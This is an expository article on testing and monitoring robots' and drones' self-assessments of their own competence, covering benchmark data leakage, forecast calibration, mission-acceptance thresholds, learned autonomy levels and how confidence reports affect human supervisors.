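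Engineers often divide their data at random instead. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), a practitioner describes pooling images from different vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. Pictures of the same street can then end up in both sets. Another participant blamed leakage on repeated re-splitting, which leaves no data that the developers haven't already used. One warning sign was unexpectedly good performance in situations with little data.

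Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured the effect on NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark. In NAVSIM, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each driving model twice, once on the usual data and once on data from separate areas, then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The score, out of 100, penalizes leaving the road, collisions, near-collisions and slow progress.

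| Driving model | Score, usual training | Score, separate areas | Complete failures, usual training | Complete failures, separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

DrivoR's score dropped by only 3.4 points, but it failed completely on twice as many scenes. Ego-MLP can't recognize places, so its smaller drop gives a rough idea of how much the difference between the training sets matters by itself. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction and only 0.7 elsewhere. The models trained on the usual data also drew roads that no camera could see. On another dataset, nuScenes, a geographic split cut one model's mapping accuracy by 59% and raised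 its collision rate from 0.08% to 0.79%.

Löwens and colleagues had reached a different conclusion after removing Pittsburgh from the training data. DrivoR's score did not drop on their test, which included artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with the other two camera-based models, their Pittsburgh scores fell by about 11 points. Memorized streets clearly inflate scores on recorded drives, but it is still an open question whether they do so on re-rendered ones.

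Those scores measure driving, but *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in the score of a system that predicts a robot's failures. That score is the average share of failures detected in time, across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Alarms that were equally common on good and bad runs would score at most 20%.

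| Tasks held back | Score on familiar tasks | Score on held-back tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual simulated tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| A whole skill, such as stacking | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| One of eight tasks on a real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 |

On the real robot, the predictor was therefore only slightly better than chance on an unfamiliar task. The researchers also set alarm thresholds to meet targets for false alarms and timely detections. These targets held in every certified run on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of runs, depending on how strict the target was. In 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, the method could not certify any threshold, so an operator would learn before deployment that the data can't support the requested error rates.

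Random splits can also lead engineers to choose the wrong system. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compared 112 configurations of a sensor-based model. Median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on unseen devices and 0.532 on unseen people. Among the configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher scores tended to do worse on unseen devices and people. Poh and colleagues' driving models, by contrast, ranked in the same order under both splits.

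Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, found that a near-infrared camera seemed better than a colour camera at detecting the edges of rice paddies, but only when the training data included the test sites. Holding back one site wasn't enough to settle the comparison, because two results that favoured the near-infrared camera at that site reversed when Kang held back a different one. With only three sites in the dataset, even holding back each in turn provides few independent tests.

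A test on new sites can also be too pessimistic. If the drone will spend next year at the same ten masts, its engineers should test on later flights at those masts, because its experience there is an advantage.

### When the machine supplies its own evidence

Israelsen and colleagues compare an overconfident machine to people who overrate themselves because they lack the skill needed to notice their mistakes. If the inspection drone's model underestimates gusts, the drone will plan bad flights and also predict that they will go well. Their framework offers some protection, because low confidence in the drone's model casts doubt on any forecast that depends on it, and a person sets the standard for success. But they concede that this protection is limited, since the data behind the assessment still come largely from the machine's own version of the task.

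A good Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that the drone's self-assessment is accurate. If the test missions are simulated with the same gust model the drone uses for its predictions, a good score shows only that the calculations are consistent. Real missions can mislead too if the drone labels its own outcomes. For example, if it fails four of ten strong-wind missions but fails to detect two of those failures, it records eight successes instead of six.

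| Forecast for each flight | Brier score with the drone's labels | Brier score with a technician's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.24 |

With its own labels, the drone would appear perfectly calibrated at 80%, and engineers would reject the more accurate forecast.

Testing the drone's self-assessment independently requires outcome records that the drone neither produces nor interprets. A technician can inspect it for damage without seeing its forecast, the customer can check the photographs, and a wind sensor on the mast can show whether the drone's own reading was right. Podolinsky and colleagues used a separate AI model, Gemini, to label when each failure began in videos of their robots. Such labels don't depend on the robots' self-assessments, but a person should still check a sample of them.

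An outside evaluator can also choose the test flights and keep the conditions secret until the forecasts are in. This prevents the drone's developers from preparing for the test, even unintentionally.

### Watching for forecasts that go out of date

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that people working with a robot had fewer task failures when it reported a self-assessment beforehand. According to the paper, such a report can quickly become stale during longer or more complex work, leading people to push the robot beyond its limits without realizing it. Makers of automated vehicles will be legally required to monitor performance after sale, but a drone operator needs to monitor both the drone's performance and its forecasts of that performance.

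A simple method is to compare the number of failures in each block of 20 flights with the number forecast. A forecast success rate of 97% per flight implies an average of 0.6 failures per block. If the operator sets an alarm at three failures, a drone whose true success rate is 97% will trigger it in about 2% of blocks, or about once every 950 flights. After a move to the coast, where the success rate is 79%, a block has an 81% chance of triggering it.

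The alarm should depend on the forecasts as well as the number of failures. If the software forecast a 98.9% chance of success for ten of the coastal flights and 60% for the other ten, those forecasts imply about four failures, so four would be no reason to distrust it. The alarm should also respond to unexpected success. If the drone completes ten flights in a row that were each forecast at 60%, which would happen only 0.6% of the time if the forecasts were accurate, the forecasts are probably too low.

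For rare conditions, engineers need a measure that can reveal problems after fewer flights. At the old site, the drone would take about 400 flights to collect 20 in strong wind. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) includes the difference between predicted and actual completion time among its measures. Engineers can calculate this difference for every completed flight, so they may see that strong-wind flights are taking four minutes longer than predicted before any of them fails.

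When the alarm sounds, the operator should switch to a more cautious estimate while engineers look for the cause. The engineers should check the labels and sensors first, since a broken wind sensor can make a good estimator look bad. If they correct the estimator using the block of flights that triggered the alarm, they need new flights to test it. Cao and colleagues likewise used separate data to build their first model, to train a second model that checks it, and to test both.

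Software updates and repairs should trigger a new estimate without waiting for an alarm, and that estimate should give less weight to missions flown before the change. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Podolinsky and colleagues can retrain their failure predictor in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card and reset its alarm threshold in under 2 milliseconds. Collecting reliably labeled records from new missions takes much longer.

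Engineers should keep the old estimator running in the background and save both versions' forecasts for every flight, so that they can compare Brier scores on the same missions. Only flights where the forecasts differ help engineers choose between the versions. If the new version changes only the strong-wind forecasts, 100 flights at the old site will provide about five useful comparisons. The old version can also help explain an alarm. If its errors have grown although nobody changed it, the drone or its surroundings have probably changed.

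The software can lower its own estimate automatically, since a mistake would mainly result in a cancelled flight. A raised estimate can send the drone into danger, so a person should approve it, preferably someone who neither built the estimator nor earns money from extra flights. The approver needs a rule that was written in advance. For example, if engineers retune the flight controller, five successful strong-wind flights in a row are too few to justify a large increase. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 80% would take 14 in a row. The approver should also ask how many versions of the estimator the engineers tried on the same test flights, because the best of 20 may have scored highest by luck.

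## Deciding which missions to accept and how to gain missing experience

To turn a forecast into a decision, an operator has to put a value on success and failure. Suppose a completed flight is worth 1 to the inspection drone's operator and a failed one costs 20, mostly in damage to the drone or the mast. If the chance of success is *p*, a flight earns on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 20.

The expected value of a flight is positive when *p* is above 20/21, or about 95%. At the overall success rate of 97%, the drone would gain 0.37 per flight on average, so an operator who relied on that figure would send it into strong wind. At the strong-wind success rate of 60%, it would lose 7.4 per flight on average and should stay on the ground.

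The threshold also depends on the cost of refusing the mission and the average cost of a failure. If refusing means paying a climber an extra 2 to inspect the mast, the threshold falls to 18/21, or 86%. If refusing costs nothing but half of the failures are aborted flights that cost only 1, it falls to 91%. Operators therefore need to log what each failure cost.

### When the estimate is uncertain

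Suppose the drone gets a heavier camera and completes its first 40 flights with it. If the engineers began by treating every success rate as equally likely, they would estimate a 98% chance of success, which is above the threshold. But the one-sided 95% lower bound, the lowest success rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, is only 93%.

For a single flight, the average gain depends only on the 98% estimate. An operator who fully trusted the engineers' starting belief and could easily recover from a crash would be right to fly. When a failure would be serious, the lower bound is usually a better guide, partly because few engineers can justify that much trust in their starting belief. An error in the estimate also affects every later flight. If the true success rate is 90%, an operator who accepts 100 flights will lose about 110. An operator who picks the missions with the highest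 estimates will also tend to pick some whose estimates are too high by luck.

If the true success rate is 98%, this caution gives up an average gain of 0.58 per refused flight, or 58 over 100 refused flights. Refused flights also add nothing to the logs, so the bound doesn't change. An operator with cheap spare drones could reasonably accept 80% confidence instead of 95%, which would raise the bound after 40 clean flights to 96% and allow the drone to fly.

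Calculating the lower bound from the wrong group of flights can ground the drone unnecessarily. For all 200 original flights, the lower bound of the 95% interval is 94%, which is below the threshold. For the 190 light-wind flights it is 96%, so the operator can keep flying in light wind while refusing strong wind.

### Between accepting and refusing

An operator can also change the mission, but making it smaller helps only if failure becomes less likely or less severe. Photographing only two sides of the mast, for example, reduces the value of a success to 0.5, which raises the threshold to 97.6% if a failure would be as severe as before.

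Reducing the harm from a failure helps more. Suppose the drone takes its photographs from a safe distance over open grass and turns back at the first drift alarm. If a failure then means only a wasted trip, counted as a loss of 1, the threshold drops to 50%. The strong-wind estimate of 60% is high enough, although the lower end of its interval, 26%, is not.

A standby pilot can make failure less likely, but in strong wind, raising the success rate from 60% to the original threshold would require the pilot to rescue and complete 88% of the missions that would otherwise fail. Including the pilot's pay makes the required share even higher.

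If the danger comes at one known point, such as the windward side of the mast, the drone can ask a person for a decision there and fly the rest of the mission alone. This works only if someone has the time and information to answer. Waymo's remote workers could not keep up with requests during the San Francisco power cut, and one gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

### Learning how much autonomy to use

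In a competence-aware system, a robot learns from people's responses how much help to ask for in each situation. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with four levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the person does | Responses the robot learns from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Decides beforehand whether the robot may act | Approval or disapproval |
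| Supervised | Watches and can take over | Override or no override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None |

They define competence as the level that would have the lowest total cost, including the person's time, if the robot knew exactly how the person would respond. Suppose a pilot needs 6 minutes to fly the drone past a crane by hand and 1 minute to consider its request to fly past by itself. If the pilot approves 80% of requests, asking takes an average of 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 minutes of the pilot's time. If the pilot approves only 10%, asking takes an average of 6.4 minutes, so the drone should hand over control at once.

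The robot doesn't know these percentages at first, so it learns them as it works:

1. The planner chooses an action and a level together, using only the levels currently permitted in that situation. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost. For a verified action, it allows for the chance that the person disapproves and the robot stays where it is. For a supervised action, it allows for the chance that the person takes over and moves the robot somewhere else.
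2. The robot acts at the chosen level and logs the person's response.
3. The software updates its estimate of how likely each response is.
4. Sometimes the robot tries an adjacent level, favouring levels that seem cheaper. If that level isn't yet permitted, the robot must first get permission from a person. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

Someone has to set the robot's permitted levels of autonomy at the start. If they are too strict, the robot may never reach its best level, and if there are no limits, it may try dangerous actions alone. Basich and colleagues recommend strict limits where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones where it would do little. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) separates these tentative limits, which experience can relax, from fixed ones. For example, a law might forbid a car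 to drive itself in a school zone, however well it drives there.

The 2020 study tested the method on a simulated campus delivery robot. The robot had to cross roads and pass through coloured doors, and the colours meant different things in different buildings. At first, it had to get approval or leave the action to a person at every obstacle. The table shows the share of its actions at each level as it repeated one delivery.

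| Level | At the start | After 25 deliveries | After 100 | After 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By the 150th delivery, after about 275 human responses, the robot was using the best level in nearly every situation it could still encounter. When each delivery had a random start and destination, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses, but it then chose well across almost the whole campus. All of these responses came from help the robot needed anyway, so training it created no extra work.

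A simulated car learned to pass an obstruction by driving through the oncoming lane. It reached the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 responses, and had too little experience to learn it in the rest. The researchers deliberately limited how far the car could generalize, so if a person let it edge out while an oncoming vehicle was far away, it could not treat that as permission at any other distance.

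Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually find its best level in every situation, but only if each situation keeps recurring and people respond consistently. Strong wind is too rare at the inspection drone's old site for the proof to offer much assurance. People may also change their responses as they get to know the robot, so the researchers suggest a training period for supervisors.

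A more basic limitation is that the robot learns what people will allow, which may differ from what it can do. Its model of the physical effects of its actions comes from its designers. A supervisor who underestimates the robot will restrict it unnecessarily, and one who approves too readily could teach it to act alone where it often fails. Basich and colleagues see human judgement as an advantage because a person may notice black ice that the robot's sensors miss. An operator can keep this advantage and still require a good record of outcomes before permitting unsupervised flight.

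People's responses can also reveal a condition that the robot has overlooked. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that asks for permission to open doors and is refused half the time. The answers look random to the robot, but if it starts to take door size into account, it may find that the person approves every light door and rejects every heavy one.

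Their software looks for situations where it can't confidently predict any response, then searches the available sensor data for a feature that would explain why the responses differ. In simulation, this version found the missing features and operated at lower cost than the original. In the same way, an inspection drone might discover that its pilot rejects flights near buildings in strong wind, if its data include the buildings. But if the pilot is simply inconsistent, the search may find a false explanation.

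### Widening the record safely

Gated exploration moves one level at a time and requires permission. An operator can apply the same rule to conditions. If the drone has flown in winds up to 11 m/s, the next trials might be at 11 to 13 m/s, in dry daylight, with the same camera and a pilot watching. If the operator added darkness at the same time and the drone failed, the operator wouldn't know whether wind or darkness was responsible. Strong wind at night would still need its own trials later.

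The operator should decide beforehand what will stop the trials, such as a drift of more than 2 m, because a near miss gives a warning with much less damage than a crash. Small steps still leave some risk. The team that lost the underwater vehicle Ran had also built up to its hardest dives in stages.

Simulation can help engineers choose the next step, but they should first check it against real missions. They can enter the wind from the ten strong-wind logs and compare the simulated drift with the recorded drift. If the simulator predicts 1 m on flights where the drone drifted 3 m, it will probably underestimate drift in stronger wind too. Engineers should repeat the comparison after each stage of trials. They shouldn't count simulated flights as real ones.

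### The price of 62 clean flights

Suppose engineers redesign the drone for strong wind, so its ten old strong-wind flights no longer count. By the formula for records without failures, it needs 62 successful strong-wind flights in a row before the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate exceeds 20/21. At the old site, where one flight in twenty is in strong wind, it would need about 1,240 ordinary missions to get them.

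Staged trials let the operator use the drone sooner, because a stage with cheaper failures has a lower threshold.

| How the drone flies in strong wind | Cost of a failure | Success rate needed | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over open grass, turning back at the first alarm | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Near the mast, with a pilot ready to take over | 5 | 83% | 17 |
| Near the mast, without a pilot | 20 | 95% | 62 |

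The cheap first stage usually exposes a redesign that didn't work. A drone that still succeeded only 60% of the time would have an 8% chance of completing five clean flights. Flights from an easier stage count towards a harder one only if they test the same abilities. A flight where the pilot took over doesn't count as a clean flight for an unaided drone.

The full test is hard to pass even for a good drone. A drone with a true success rate of 98% has only a 29% chance of completing 62 flights in a row. If it fails once, it needs 98 flights in total to pass. The trials should also take place on many different days. If the drone flies six times on each windy day and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, 62 flights provide only about as much information as 41 independent ones.

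Suppose each trial flight earns nothing and costs 0.3 in crew time. A series of 62 without a failure then costs 18.6, almost as much as one failed mission. If the drone then succeeds on 98% of its strong-wind missions, it earns an average of 0.58 on each and recovers the cost of the trials after about 32 of them. At 200 missions a year, that would take just over three years at the old site but about four months at the coast, where half the flights are in strong wind. The operator at the old site might sensibly skip the trials and wait for calmer days.

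### How reports affect human supervisors

A person often makes the final decision, so researchers have tested whether a machine's self-assessment helps people decide. Israelsen and colleagues describe a study in which 255 participants supervised simulated deliveries by the doughnut truck, with or without its self-confidence reports. Participants lost heavily if the motorcycle gang caught the truck but only a little if they cancelled a delivery. Those who saw the reports performed better and trusted the truck slightly more.

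*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* describes a different test, with 155 online participants. Each guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden map with craters that ended the task. They could let the robot drive, drive it themselves or abort. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move by hand. Aborting left 2 points, so letting the robot continue was better than aborting if its chance of success was above 40%. The drone's operator, with a threshold of 95%, should give up much more readily.

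Before some tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received reports based on 100 simulated runs of the task, and others received random reports. Participants failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no reports. They also aborted more often, so they avoided some of the failures by aborting tasks rather than completing them.

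The reports did not significantly increase trust, and good driving had a much larger effect. Participants generally took over more when the robot reported low confidence, but they tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so showing operators an untested estimate could seriously mislead them. The researchers left the random reports out of their main comparison of failures, so that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on accuracy.

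Israelsen and colleagues also cite *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), which compared a robot's self-assessments with random reports. It found that the self-assessments improved performance and helped people choose when to rely on the robot. They also increased trust, so the evidence on trust is mixed.

There is much less evidence from real robots. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a demonstration in which an unexpected obstacle blocked a wheeled robot that could not drive around it by itself. The plan was for the robot to report its reduced confidence and for a supervisor to steer it past the obstacle, then return control. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew the system well, so the demonstration can't show how an ordinary operator would respond.

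The wording of a report can also affect whether an operator accepts a mission. On the scale for the simulated fixed-wing drone that visited targets, "very good" confidence begins at a 75% chance of success when the only outcomes are success and failure. If the inspection drone used that scale, it could report "very good" confidence in a mission that would lose its operator 4.25 on average.
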